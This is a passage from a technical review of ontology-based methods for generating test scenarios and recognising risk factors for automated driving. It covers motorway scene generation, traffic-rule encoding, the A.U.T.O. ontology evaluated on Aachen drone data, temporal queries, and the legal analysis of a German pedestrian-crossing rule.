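The surroundings multiply this number. Three speed rules, two types of barrier and four kinds of weather give 24 possible settings. One of the speed rules sets separate limits for each lane, which requires three lanes, so only 16 settings are valid on this road. The total is 16 × 18 = 288 scenes, compared with 24 × 192 = 4,608 without pruning.

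The constraints removed 94% of the combinations, but each new list still multiplies the number of scenes. Adding a list of three kinds of roadworks would turn the 288 scenes into 864, unless new constraints excluded some of them.

Testers therefore often run only a selection. In *Ontology based test generation*, Li, Tao and Wotawa (2020) convert ontologies into input for combinatorial testing, which typically requires every combination of two or three options to occur in at least one test. For example, six lists of five options each have 15,625 full combinations, but 25 well-chosen tests can include every pair of options. These tests include at most a fifth of the combinations of three, so they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when it is dark, the road is wet and a lorry blocks the view.

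Another way to reduce the number of scenarios is to group similar ones. *Txt2Sce* (2025) sorts numerical attributes such as visual range into five equal bins to find similar scenarios to remove. If visual range ran from 0 to 500 metres, values of 5 and 95 metres would fall into the same bin, although they make very different demands on a driver.

### From scenes to simulation files

A follow-up paper, *Wissensbasierte Szenariengenerierung für Betriebsszenarien auf deutschen Autobahnen* (Bagschik, Menzel and colleagues, 2018), adds an end scene to each start scene to show what happens next. In one example, car 1 is behind car 2 in the right lane. Car 2 can only follow its lane, because German drivers must keep right, but car 1 can follow car 2, approach it or move left. This gives three start scenes. If car 1 follows, the two speeds are equal; if it approaches or moves left, it must be faster.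 The program then moves the slowest vehicle forward by one position and the faster ones by more, and rejects the end scene if their paths collide.

This version had about 300 classes and generated 12,475 scenarios with four vehicles each. The team checked 700 of them individually against the knowledge in the ontology. Such a check can reveal mistakes in the program but not gaps in the ontology.

These are "functional" scenarios, which describe events in words. A "logical" scenario replaces the words with ranges of numbers, and a concrete scenario fixes each number. Menzel and colleagues wrote a program that does most of this translation. It produces simulator files in OpenDRIVE, a format for roads, and OpenSCENARIO, a format for traffic and weather, with one valid default value for each parameter. It also records constraints on the values, for example that an approaching vehicle must be faster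 than the one ahead.

Menzel and colleagues selected 30 of the more than 10,000 generated scenarios to test different parts of the program, and the simulator ran all 30 as described. Every vehicle followed a script, so the trial tested the translation and not an automated driving system. The translation rules were written directly into the program's source code, the same kind of hidden assumption that had been a weakness of the database. They recommend moving the rules into an explicit model, such as an ontology.

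### Turning a traffic rule around

The motorway generator does not say what an automated vehicle should do in its scenes. Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*, start from traffic rules instead, so that each scenario comes with a requirement. They encoded parts of the UK Highway Code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. One of their example rules concerns a car c, a pedestrian p, a lane l and the action d of driving forward. Leaving out the conditions that state these types, it reads:

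isOn(c, l) ∧ isOn(p, l) ∧ isFrontOf(p, c) → mustNot(c, d)

If the car and the pedestrian are in the same lane and the pedestrian is in front, the car must not drive forward. To generate a scenario, they swap the two sides:

mustNot(c, d) → isOn(c, l) ∧ isOn(p, l) ∧ isFrontOf(p, c)

The program creates a car, a pedestrian and a lane with no relations between them, and states that the car must not drive forward. The reasoner then puts the pedestrian in front of the car.

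The swapped rule is false as a statement about traffic, since a car may also have to stop for a red light. It still works as an instruction for building a scene if the engineer selects the rules carefully. If the engineer also activated a swapped rule about red lights, the reasoner would add a red light to the same scene, and a car that stopped for the light would pass the test even if it had not detected the pedestrian.

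Bruto da Costa and colleagues applied the method to pedestrian crossings and overtaking. For the crossing, they generated a logical scenario on a two-lane urban road, with a pedestrian 10 to 20 metres ahead of the car. The encoded rule requires the car to stop when a pedestrian is on the crossing. Under the Highway Code, drivers should also look out for people waiting to cross, but the encoded rule has no condition for them, so a generator that uses only this rule will never place a pedestrian waiting at the kerb.

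An overtaking manoeuvre has several phases, each with its own conditions. For n conditions, Bruto da Costa and colleagues propose n + 1 scenarios: one in which all the conditions hold, and one for each condition that fails. Ten conditions therefore need 11 scenarios instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination, but this leaves out cases in which two conditions fail together. Their published example, however, combines two failures. A car behind the automated vehicle pulls out to overtake first, and later the car being overtaken speeds up and closes the gap. A vehicle that correctly stays in its lane at the start may never encounter the second failure.

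The conclusion of each rule can serve as a pass or fail criterion. It can show whether a car drove forward when it was forbidden to or failed to stop when it had to, but not whether it stopped smoothly or with its bumper over the first stripe. The example rule also gives no distance, so taken literally it forbids driving whenever a pedestrian is anywhere ahead in the lane, unless the definition of isFrontOf sets a limit. Similarly, "suitable gap" in the overtaking rule needs a number before a program can check it.

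Another problem is that the overtaking rules conclude only that the car *can* overtake, so a car that never overtakes would pass every one of these tests. The rules also don't forbid overtaking when a condition fails. Bruto da Costa and colleagues treat overtaking in that case as a breach, which is a sensible reading of the Highway Code, but the formulas would have to say that the car can overtake *only if* the conditions hold.

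They also suggest using the rules to search for deadlocks, situations in which the rules forbid every action. A program that applied this definition literally would not report the apparent deadlock between the four cars that must all yield to each other at an unregulated crossing, because none of the rules in that example forbids reversing.

Bruto da Costa and colleagues did not test a driving system, and people had to translate the rules by hand. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to extract the content of traffic rules and generate test scenarios from it. This saves work, but someone still has to check the result against the law.

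### Crossing behaviours with operating conditions

An operational design domain describes where a vehicle can drive, but not what it must be able to do there. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, propose a list of 21 behaviours to fill this gap. The authors work at Torc Robotics, a company that develops self-driving lorries. Eight behaviours belong to highways, eight to cities and five to "hubs", the yards where lorries queue and dock. They combine each behaviour b with a choice of parameters ω from six layers:

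S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω, where ω ∈ Ω₁ × … × Ω₆

Each Ω is the set of possible values in one layer, and the result S is a family of scenarios. In one example, a vehicle has to change lanes on a three-lane highway at night in the rain, while another vehicle cuts into the target lane with an initial time to collision of 1.5 seconds. To pass the test, the first vehicle must keep a minimum time to collision, limit its sideways acceleration and settle close to the centre of the lane within three seconds.

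These criteria can be used to judge how well the vehicle drives, unlike the rules of Bruto da Costa and colleagues. However, most of the limits are still symbols rather than numbers. Shinde and colleagues raise the minimum time to collision by 20% for rain and darkness, but they call this figure illustrative and do not give the base value. A test team would have to choose and justify the numbers.

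The formula also has no term for constraints. If each layer had five options (an invented figure), it would give 21 × 5⁶ = 328,125 families, including some in which a lorry aligns with a loading bay in the middle of a motorway. The rules in the motorway ontology exclude such combinations. The paper calls its list incomplete and leaves a score for measuring coverage to future work.

### What the generators leave out

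An engineer who writes 75 rules does not imagine all 1,016 scenes generated from them, and some of those scenes may reveal a requirement that the team had missed. Bagschik and colleagues also argue that people can find gaps more easily in the ontology than in the scenes. The absence of roadworks, for example, is obvious from a list of classes, but a reader could go through hundreds of motorway scenes without noticing it.

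But a generator does not even cover every combination of the things in its ontology. The motorway generator ignores the size of vehicles and puts one in each position, so it never places two motorcycles beside one lorry. It also leaves out paths that cross and sudden lane changes that break the rule to keep right. In the two-car example, a rule that cars may move left only to pass a car ahead would reduce the 18 scenes to 14. The four lost scenes are those in which a driver pulls out for no apparent reason, which an automated vehicle should be able to handle.

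Bagschik and colleagues excluded these cases because they wanted normal traffic, and they note that developers can change the rules to include them. Menzel and colleagues warn that constraints must be chosen carefully so that they exclude only irrelevant scenarios. A reviewer of a safety case would therefore need to see the list of exclusions as well as the number of scenarios.

Omissions from the written knowledge are harder to deal with. The taxonomy of Shinde and colleagues lists responding to emergency vehicles only among the highway behaviours, so a team that followed its headings would generate no scenario with an ambulance at a city junction. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* that new kinds of objects keep appearing on the road. They also note that tables of options can produce unusual combinations but miss cases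 that depend on the order of events, such as a pedestrian who disappears behind a turning car and reappears on the other side.

In *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems*, Cui, Dicheva and colleagues (2025) developed metrics to compare their ontology with two from industry. Such a comparison can show what one ontology lacks and another contains, but not what all three omit.

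The claim that nothing new can come out has one partial exception. When an automated driving system replaces one of the scripted vehicles, it may brake where the script specified a lane change, and the surrounding traffic can end up in an arrangement the generator never listed. Menzel and colleagues see this as a problem because the simulation may no longer test what it was meant to test. The new arrangement could also expose unexpected behaviour, though only with the objects and road layouts already in the simulation.

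New kinds of objects and events have to come from other sources, mainly recorded traffic. But as Menzel and colleagues explain, recordings show what a test vehicle has encountered, not how much of its operational design domain remains. Both teams therefore recommend combining recordings with written knowledge. A German project on motorway scenarios, *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von Grundszenarien für die Bundesautobahn*, applied its definitions to highD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic, and then used the results to improve the definitions.

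## Recognising risk factors in recorded city traffic

A recording of city traffic is a long list of positions, speeds and outlines, most of it uneventful. To use the recording in a safety case, engineers have to find the risky moments, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Westhofen and colleagues built the Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology (A.U.T.O.) so that a reasoner could search for these moments.

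One way to recognise risk in recorded traffic is to look for "criticality phenomena", which are factors, or combinations of factors, associated with a higher risk to the people involved if the situation continues. In one example, a kindergarten stands beside the road, so children are around at pick-up time. They can behave unpredictably, and a driver may have to brake hard. Common risk measures, such as the time left before a collision, indicate the risk only at the end of this sequence. A program that recognised the kindergarten and the time of day could identify it earlier.

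An earlier analysis had catalogued roughly 300 such factors in ordinary language, and Westhofen and colleagues formalised 16 of them. For each factor, they wrote an axiom or a rule, added the classes it needed, and defined those classes in turn until only basic concepts remained. Every class therefore has a documented reason to exist, which a reviewer might ask for if, for example, an ontology distinguishes bicycles from other small personal vehicles. Westhofen and colleagues found such reasons missing in earlier ontologies. Their references to the factors contain slips, however, such as numbering the occluded pedestrian as factor 157 in the main text and factor 160 in the appendix.

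A.U.T.O. consists of 26 OWL files. Some implement the six-layer model of city traffic. These define general classes such as "lane" in one file and particular kinds of lane in another, so that developers can replace the details without changing the rest. Other files cover subjects that apply across the layers, including time, geometry, physics and perception.

### Seven questions, three tests

Westhofen and colleagues designed the ontology to answer seven "competency questions". Questions labelled A are about recorded facts (the A-Box), and those labelled T are about the definitions (the T-Box).

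| | Question | Example | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Does a scenario belong to a given class? | Does it contain an occluded pedestrian? | Yes |
| A2 | Does a risk factor apply to this individual? | Is this pedestrian occluded? | Yes |
| A3 | Does this individual contribute to a risk factor? | Is the automated vehicle hiding someone? | Yes |
| A4 | Is an observed scenario consistent with the ontology? | Can a pedestrian move at 40 km/h? | No |
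| T1 | Can several factors occur together? | Can there be sun glare on a foggy night? | No |
| T2 | Is one factor a special case of another? | Is every occluded pedestrian an occluded road user? | No |
| T3 | Do the scenario classes cover everything? | Are left and right turns enough? | No |

The four untested questions matter for a safety case. If the reasoner proved that two factors exclude each other, nobody would have to test them together. A car in service could use A4 to detect that the traffic around it no longer matched its designers' assumptions.

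### The cyclist on the crossing

One of the 16 factors is a cyclist who rides over a pedestrian crossing and claims the right of way that belongs to pedestrians. The team first described this in words they agreed on. The cyclist is off the drivable lanes in one scene, and in the next is on the crossing and exercising a right of way.

The formal version is a rule about one cyclist in two scenes. A.U.T.O. represents the cyclist as a separate individual in each scene and links the two with the relation "identical_to". The table leaves out the conditions that assign each object to its scene.

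| Conditions | Meaning |
|---|---|
| directly_after(s₂, s₁) ∧ identical_to(b₂, b₁) | Scene s₂ comes directly after s₁, and b₁ and b₂ are the same road user |
| Bicyclist(b₁) ∧ Bicyclist(b₂) | This road user is riding a bicycle in both scenes |
| Non_Driveable_Lane(w) ∧ intersects(b₁, w) | In the first scene, the cyclist is on a pavement or similar |
| Pedestrian_Crossing(c) ∧ intersects(b₂, c) | In the second scene, the cyclist is on a pedestrian crossing |
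| Driveable_Lane(l) ∧ intersects(c, l) | The crossing lies across a traffic lane |
| Driver(d) ∧ intersects(d, l) ∧ drives(d, v) | Someone is driving a vehicle in that lane |
| has_intersecting_path(v, b₂) | The vehicle and the cyclist are on intersecting paths |
| → CP₆₉(b₂) | The cyclist is using the crossing illegitimately |

The pavement condition excludes cyclists who ride along the road and over the stripes in the normal flow of traffic. The vehicle conditions are necessary because a cyclist who crosses with no vehicle nearby does not take anyone's priority.

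The rule uses intersecting paths as a substitute for "exercising a right of way", which no sensor can measure. A program extends a straight line from each road user in the direction of travel and calculates how long each would take to reach the point where the lines meet. The paths count as intersecting if the two times add up to less than 8 seconds and differ by less than 3 seconds. For example, a car 20 metres from that point at 10 m/s needs 2 seconds, and a cyclist 6 metres away at 4 m/s needs 1.5 seconds, so their paths count as intersecting. If the cyclist were 22 metres away, the times would differ by 3.5 seconds and the paths would not count as intersecting.

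The rule can miss real conflicts and report false ones. A car that is about to turn onto the crossing may still be pointing elsewhere, so the lines don't meet and the program misses the conflict. A cyclist who has begun to slow down to let the car pass can still satisfy every condition, because the rule doesn't check who gives way.

### Exact, upper and lower approximations

"Occluded pedestrian" can have an exact definition, provided that the terms in it are clear:

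OccludedPedestrian ≡ Is_Occlusion ⊓ ∃is_occluded.Pedestrian

"Misconduct" covers too many kinds of behaviour to define completely, so Westhofen and colleagues list only some sufficient conditions, namely driving at night without lights and the cyclist's misuse of the crossing. They call this an under-approximation and write it with the symbol ⊒. The reasoner can use it to confirm misconduct but not to rule it out.

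An over-approximation, written with ⊑, gives a necessary condition instead. A pedestrian or cyclist "with road access" must be near a drivable lane:

RoadAccess ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser ⊓ ∃is_near.Driveable_Lane

"Near" means closer than 4 metres. The reasoner can rule out road access for someone who is provably further away, but it can never confirm that someone has access. An ontology can also combine the two forms. For instance, an engineer could add that anyone within 1 metre of the lane with no fence in between has road access, which would leave only the cases between the two limits undecided.

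The main text defines road access with ⊑, which would never produce a positive finding. However, the appendix uses ≡, and the evaluation reports positive findings. Under the appendix's definition, everyone within 4 metres of a lane has road access, including a person waiting behind a railing.

Most of the other thresholds are equally sharp. Rain is heavy at 10 mm per hour or more but less than 50, and extremely heavy above 50, so exactly 50 mm per hour falls into neither class. This gap is easy to close, but a sharp limit for a term like "heavy rain" is harder to justify. Westhofen and colleagues name crisp concepts as one of their two main assumptions.

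### Geometry from ordinary code

Python code again does the geometric calculations outside the ontology and adds the results to the A-Box as facts. To find occlusions, the code draws a circle around an observer and works out which part of the circle each object hides. If any part of another object lies in a hidden area, the code adds an individual of the class Is_Occlusion. If the hidden object is a pedestrian, the reasoner then classifies this individual as an occluded pedestrian.

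The reasoner's conclusions can lead to further calculations in the code. For example, once the reasoner has inferred that an object belongs to a certain class, a calculation written for that class may apply to it. The program therefore alternates between the code and the reasoner until the code adds nothing new.

This works well for recorded facts, but the meaning of "near" is defined in the Python code, which the reasoner cannot access. If one class contained pairs of objects less than 4 metres apart and another contained pairs more than 10 metres apart, the reasoner could not prove that no pair belongs to both. The untested questions T1 to T3 depend on proofs of this kind. Westhofen and colleagues acknowledge that such questions require a logic that includes space and time, and that OWL 2 cannot fully express the usual systems for spatial and temporal reasoning.

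### Slicing the data by time

Real recordings are large. In an example by Westhofen and colleagues, a complex city scene contains 80 dynamic objects and 200 parts of the road and its surroundings. With three scenes per second for 30 seconds, that makes 280 × 90 = 25,200 individuals. The paper gives a figure ten times as high, and the error grows in the numbers of possible pairs and triples of individuals:

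| | Printed | Recomputed | Within single scenes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 250,000 | 25,200 | 25,200 |
| Pairs | 62.5 billion | 635 million | 7.1 million |
| Triples | 15.6 quadrillion | 16 trillion | 2 billion |

Even the corrected numbers are too large for a reasoner to process easily. But most of the combinations are irrelevant. For example, the program doesn't need the distance between a car in one scene and a lane in another. If it considers only combinations within the same scene, there are 90 times fewer pairs and 8,100 times fewer triples (last column).

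Some factors, including the cyclist's misuse of the crossing, still depend on more than one scene. For these, Westhofen and colleagues propose a method they call temporal slicing:

1. The program runs the code and the reasoner on each scene separately.
2. It merges the scenes, links the individuals that represent the same road user, and keeps only one copy of things that don't change, such as lanes.
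3. It works out which classes and relations are connected, directly or through other axioms, to concepts of time. It then removes the individuals that have nothing to do with them.
4. It runs the code and the reasoner again on this smaller A-Box, and finally puts the removed individuals back.

In the cyclist's case, step 1 establishes that someone is cycling on the pavement in one scene and on the crossing in another. Step 4 only has to connect these findings.

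### Four intersections in Aachen

Westhofen and colleagues tested the program on inD, a dataset of more than 11,500 road users that drones filmed at four intersections in Aachen, Germany. They selected four scenarios from each intersection. The 16 scenarios last 180 seconds in total and include 361 road users. Sampling one scene per second produced 183 scenes.

Because of the amount of data, the reasoning was run on single scenes only. Temporal slicing was therefore not tested on the 16 scenarios, and the results do not include the cyclist rule, which needs two scenes.

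The program inferred 114,922 risk factors, or 628 per scene. Westhofen and colleagues divide this by all 361 road users and report about 1.74 factors per road user per scene. But no scene contains all 361. On average there were about 23 road users in each scenario, and dividing by 23 gives about 28 factors per road user per scene. Their own breakdown by intersection supports the higher figure:

| Factors per road user per scene | Int. 1 | Int. 2 | Int. 3 | Int. 4 |
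|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded traffic infrastructure | 21.78 | 13.13 | 47.66 | 32.08 |
| Occlusion | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Occluded pedestrian | 0.81 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| High relative speed | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.99 |
| Small distance | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist with road access | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Intersecting paths | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
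| Strong braking | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 25.2 | 17.3 | 50.2 | 35.8 |

Occluded infrastructure, such as a lane marking under a parked car, makes up between 76% and 95% of each sum. The definition of occlusion explains much of this. It assumes that observers can see in all directions, so a marking behind a driver's back can count. It is also two-dimensional, so a low wall hides as much as a lorry. And it has no minimum, so a marking counts as occluded even if only 1% of it is out of sight.

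"High relative speed" is similarly broad. It applies when two road users' velocities differ by at least a quarter of the speed limit, or of the road user's top speed if that is lower. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the threshold for cars is 12.5 km/h, so two cars passing in opposite directions, each at 20 km/h, exceed it with a relative speed of 40 km/h.

A factor that applies almost everywhere doesn't help an engineer find the dangerous moments. Westhofen and colleagues say the high counts raise the question of how specific their definitions are. They did not compare the program's findings with human judgements of the same scenes, so the evaluation cannot show how many of the 114,922 findings a traffic expert would accept.

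### A near miss and a missed braking manoeuvre

Single conflicts are easier to assess. In one 6.6-second inD scenario, a car approaches an intersection while parked vehicles hide a pedestrian. The pedestrian appears and the driver brakes hard. The program recognised that the car and the pedestrian were hidden from each other, that their relative speed was high and that the car was passing parked vehicles. It then found that the car and the pedestrian were close to each other.

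The hard braking went undetected because the car decelerated at slightly less than the threshold of 4.61 m/s². Lowering the threshold would catch this case but create borderline cases at the new value. Westhofen and colleagues see this as an inherent limit of yes-or-no factors.

Westhofen and colleagues also tested whether occlusions and intersecting paths tend to occur together, using 1,386 pairs of a car and a pedestrian. Only eight pairs had intersecting paths. Seven of these also had an occlusion, compared with 846 of the other 1,378. The phi coefficient, which measures the association between two yes-or-no properties on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.04, which they describe as a minor positive correlation.

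Only eight pairs had intersecting paths, too few to support much of a conclusion. With so few, phi would have reached only 0.06 even if all eight had involved an occlusion, so the low value does not show that the link is weak. The eight pairs don't establish a link either, because if occlusions were equally common in all pairs, at about 62%, seven or more of the eight would involve one by chance about one time in eight.

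A second hypothesis was that paths intersect more often after an occlusion than before it. The published result, however, is about small distances rather than intersecting paths. Small distances began on average 0.87 seconds after occlusions, but with a standard deviation of 5.83 seconds, so the order varied.

Finally, Westhofen and colleagues compared the program's findings with two established risk measures in a conflict between two vehicles. The time to collision fell to 0.6 seconds, and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash reached 11.8 m/s², more than most cars can achieve. The program had detected an occlusion before the encounter and high relative speeds during it. Both factors are very common in the data, so their presence here is weak evidence that they predict danger. The researchers say that a safety case would need statistics from representative scenarios.

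All of these results assume that the A-Box describes the street perfectly. This is more reasonable for drone data than for data from a car's own sensors, because a drone can record both a pedestrian and the van that hides the pedestrian from the driver. The car's sensors, with the same blocked view as the driver, would miss the pedestrian, so the car's A-Box would omit them.

Westhofen and colleagues also report that the Pellet reasoner needed a lot of time and memory to process the inD data, and that many other reasoners were no longer maintained. They suggest extending the slicing method or leaving temporal reasoning to a different kind of program.

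### Asking questions about time

The group later chose to build the questions about time into the reasoner. In *Ontologies as a connecting and formal element for developing automated systems*, Westhofen gives the example of a pedestrian hidden from view while a car is passing parked vehicles on a two-lane city road, which such a program should recognise. Passing has a beginning, a middle and an end, and the 2022 program had to define it in Python because the definition was too complex for a rule.

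*Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2024) introduced a query language for this purpose. A query describes a situation with variables, and the program returns every combination of individuals that fits. The language combines ordinary database conditions with time operators such as ◇ ("at some point"), □ ("at every moment") and U ("until"). Queries can also include time limits. For example, an engineer can ask for every vehicle x and parked vehicle y such that y is at some point in front of x and then stays close beside x until y is behind x.

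Because of the open-world assumption, the program returns only answers that are certain. Suppose a recording shows a woman driving a car at one moment and contains no information about the next. Under the ontology, nobody can be a driver and a pedestrian at the same time. The query ◇¬Pedestrian(x), which searches for anyone who is not a pedestrian at some point, returns the woman. The query □¬Pedestrian(x), which searches for anyone who is never a pedestrian, returns nobody, because she may have got out of the car.

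Such queries take more computation when they contain the word "or". If the ontology includes the rule that every human is a driver or a pedestrian, and the data record only that Jon is a human, then "Jon is a driver or a pedestrian" is certain, but neither half is. A program that checked the halves separately would miss this answer. Finding it requires a slower method that considers both halves together.

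To handle time, the 2024 program turned each query into a small state machine and ran it through the recording to check a possible answer. Checking every possible answer this way was impractical, so a fast first pass excluded most of them using only queries without "or". On one test set, the first pass excluded between 97.9% and 99.7% of the possible answers and had already found all the correct ones.

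The group tested the program on artificial traffic because its real drone data were proprietary and could not be scaled up. By then A.U.T.O. had 676 classes, 213 relations and 1,449 axioms. Each test simulated 20 seconds of traffic at a T-junction or a crossroads, with ten scenes per second. One T-junction with only 46 individuals required 647,847 statements. The fastest query took 26 seconds, but a search for vehicles that changed lanes without signalling exceeded the ten-hour limit at all but the smallest crossroads.

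### How much faster the queries became

*Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting* (Westhofen, Jung and Neider, 2025) replaces the state machine with a simpler method that splits a condition into a part about the present and a part about the future. For example, "P at some point" means the same as "P now, or P at some point from the next moment on". The program answers the part about the present, moves on by one moment and repeats this with the rest. Because the data for each moment are separate, it can check the two sides of an "or" between the present and the future independently. It needs the slow method only for an "or" within a single moment.

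The new program was faster on all 70 tests. In three of them, the old program had exceeded ten hours, while the new one finished in 3.5, 5.7 and 7.9 hours. On the others it was on average 19 times as fast, with a standard deviation of 46. Such a large spread means that the average is a poor guide to any particular query, as the largest traffic tests that both programs completed show:

| Query | Place | Old program | New program | Speed-up |
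|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths that intersect with a pedestrian's or cyclist's | T-junction | 626 s | 17 s | 36× |
| | Crossroads | 457 s | 24 s | 19× |
| Passing parked vehicles | T-junction | 2,938 s | 133 s | 22× |
| | Crossroads | 351 s | 1.5 s | 240× |
| Turning right | T-junction | 1,420 s | 904 s | 1.6× |
| | Crossroads | 2,209 s | 1,500 s | 1.5× |
| Changing lanes without signalling | T-junction | 13,409 s | 4,971 s | 2.7× |
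| | Crossroads | 31,733 s | 7,207 s | 4.4× |

The 240-fold gain comes from a search for parked vehicles at a crossroads that has none. The new program completed this search with a single simple query. Half of the gains in the table are less than fivefold, and 30 of the 70 tests used a small right-of-way example with only three moments.

The slowest query in the table still took two hours for 20 seconds of traffic. At that rate, an hour of traffic at the same crossroads would take 15 days on one computer. This could be acceptable for a few selected conflicts, but not for all the data from a fleet of test cars. Westhofen and colleagues also identified a family of queries that never need the slow method. A program can quickly check whether a query belongs to this family, so engineers could run the check before a long search and perhaps rephrase the query.

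*Topllet*, the software behind the 2024 work, is public. It does not store the actual times of the scenes, so a limit such as "within three seconds" becomes a number of steps, and a missing scene would distort the limit. One of its examples checks whether a vehicle gives way to people on two-wheelers. The program returns one answer if the vehicle does and none if it doesn't. But under the open-world assumption, an empty result does not prove a violation, so a tester who wants to report one needs a separate query to prove that the vehicle failed to give way.

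## From a paragraph of the German traffic code to required behaviour

To report that a vehicle failed to give way, a tester needs to know what the vehicle was required to do. Traffic codes are rarely precise enough to settle this for a machine. For example, § 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) obliges drivers at a pedestrian crossing to let people cross if they recognisably want to use it. It doesn't define how a driver recognises that wish, so the developers of an automated car have to decide this themselves and may get it wrong.

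*An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte et al., 2024) proposes the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, a method for making such decisions and recording the reasons. The paper applies it to § 26, using two scenarios at the same crossing.

### Norm behaviour and target behaviour

In this method, norm behaviour is the behaviour legally, socially and ethically expected of road users in general. Target behaviour is what a road user should do in a particular scenario, based on those expectations.

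The general expectations can conflict. Passengers might want the car to stop for pedestrians only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians might expect it to slow down early. Salem and colleagues resolve such conflicts scenario by scenario and write down their assumptions each time. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022), which presents an earlier version of the method, gives the example of a solid lane marking. Drivers must generally not cross it, but if something blocks the car's own lane and the next lane is free, the developers could decide that the car may cross the line, and cite the legal defence of necessity. A court might later reject this reasoning, so the developers need to be able to show what it was.

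The method has three steps:

1. The developers choose and analyse "knowledge sources", such as a traffic code and the court rulings that help to interpret it.
2. They model the relevant things and relations in ontologies, and write rules from which a reasoner can infer the required manoeuvre.
3. The reasoner checks the model for contradictions, and experts judge whether its conclusions match the sources.

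If step 3 reveals an error, the developers go back to the rules, the ontologies or the sources, depending on the cause.

### Facts and rules from the Phenomenon-Signal Model

The method takes its concepts of "facts" and "rules" from the Phenomenon-Signal Model. Beck, Salem and colleagues developed this model in *Phenomenon-Signal Model* (2022) to work out what information an automated vehicle needs to act safely and lawfully. They borrow the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea that information gets its meaning from what the receiver already knows. For example, a traffic light turning yellow is a signal to a driver who knows the traffic code and can predict that the right of way is about to end, but only a change of colour to someone who has never seen a traffic light.

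A vehicle has to infer a circumstance such as "there is a cyclist on the crossing" from indicators it can measure, such as size, position and movement, much as a thermometer shows temperature by measuring the expansion of a liquid. If all the indicators that define a fact are present, and the vehicle has this combination stored as prior knowledge, it can establish the fact, and rules then link the fact to an action. In the model's notation, ?rQr1P means that the vehicle has captured something with the qualities of a cyclist in zone r1, and !rQr1P is the fact that a cyclist is there.

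In Beck and colleagues' example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing while a cyclist approaches it from the side. The car can always see the crossing, but it can see the cyclist's path only from further back, and it can never see the last stretch of that path before the crossing. Starting from the initial positions, the procedure applies every rule that fits, adds the results to a graph, and repeats this until no rule applies. Every path through the finished graph that ends in braking includes a capture and a fact, while the two paths that end in a collision include no capture. Developers can therefore use the graph to identify what the car must be able to do, such as detect a cyclist who is already on the crossing.

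The model includes no procedure for deriving its rules from the law, a gap that Salem and colleagues set out to fill. Beck and colleagues present the duty to stop for the cyclist as a "somewhat simplified" rule from the StVO, but a cyclist who rides across has no priority under § 26. Stopping is still sensible because it avoids a crash, but a reviewer who sees only the rule can't tell whether the team deliberately went beyond the law or misread it.

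### A legal opinion in four steps

German lawyers typically assess a case in four steps, and Salem and colleagues use the same steps to interpret § 26.

The **premise** states the question. Salem and colleagues ask which duties the driver has under § 26 in the two scenarios, although lawyers usually choose a yes-or-no question. In both scenarios, the automated car approaches a T-junction with a marked pedestrian crossing. In scenario A, a pedestrian walks directly onto the crossing. In scenario B, the pedestrian crosses the road between the car and the crossing.

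The **definition** sets out the conditions for the duty. Drivers must let a pedestrian cross if the pedestrian recognisably intends to use the crossing. Under the administrative guideline to the StVO, a crossing must have the white stripes (sign 293), and the blue sign (sign 350) also indicates it. Salem and colleagues found this step especially useful for discussions between lawyers and engineers. The lawyers need the facts to decide whether a law applies, and the engineers need them to link objects on the street to manoeuvres.

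The **subsumption** applies these conditions to the case. Both signs are present in both scenarios, and the car and the pedestrian are near the crossing. Salem and colleagues assume that the pedestrian's position signals an intention to cross. The car must therefore stop.

In both scenarios, the driver therefore has to let the pedestrian cross, which means approaching at moderate speed and stopping if necessary. Salem and colleagues also assume that the crossing is in a built-up area, because it would not otherwise be valid.

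They don't claim that this procedure guarantees compliance with the law. They note that German legal scholarship does not generally accept the formalisation of law, and that a legally sound answer would also require court decisions and commentaries.

### Two ontologies and a grid of zones

The operational domain ontology describes the street. It follows the five-layer model, without the later changes for cities, and keeps qualitative descriptions separate from numerical values. For example, it can describe a lane's width as changing evenly along its length, with the widths at the start and end as separate parameters. The crossing example uses no numbers.

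The behaviour specification ontology contains facts, manoeuvres, the car's mission and the knowledge sources, so an engineer can trace a manoeuvre back to § 26. Each manoeuvre combines a sideways component (keep lane, change lane or pass) with a lengthwise one (start, stop, follow the desired speed or follow another vehicle). The example uses two of the twelve combinations, keeping the lane while stopping and keeping the lane at the desired speed. Neither represents approaching at moderate speed, so the model omits this part of the legal result unless the developers also lower the desired speed.

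A grid of twelve zones around the car connects the two ontologies. If the pedestrian comes from the right, the two scenarios look like this:

| | Left | Straight ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two zones ahead | | Pedestrian crossing | Pedestrian in scenario A |
| One zone ahead | | | Pedestrian in scenario B |
| Level with the car | | Automated car | |
| One zone behind | | | |

The zones have no fixed size. Only a pedestrian's zone determines whether they count as near the crossing, so one step along the pavement can change the scenario from A to B.

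### Four rules

Salem and colleagues publish four of their SWRL rules, which form a chain:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The white stripes are two zones straight ahead | The car has captured sign 293 |
| 2 | The car has captured signs 293 and 350 and is near the crossing | There is a valid pedestrian crossing |
| 3 | There is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it | The pedestrian intends to cross |
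| 4 | The pedestrian intends to cross | The car keeps its lane and stops |

The third rule contains the assumption from the subsumption. In full, it reads:

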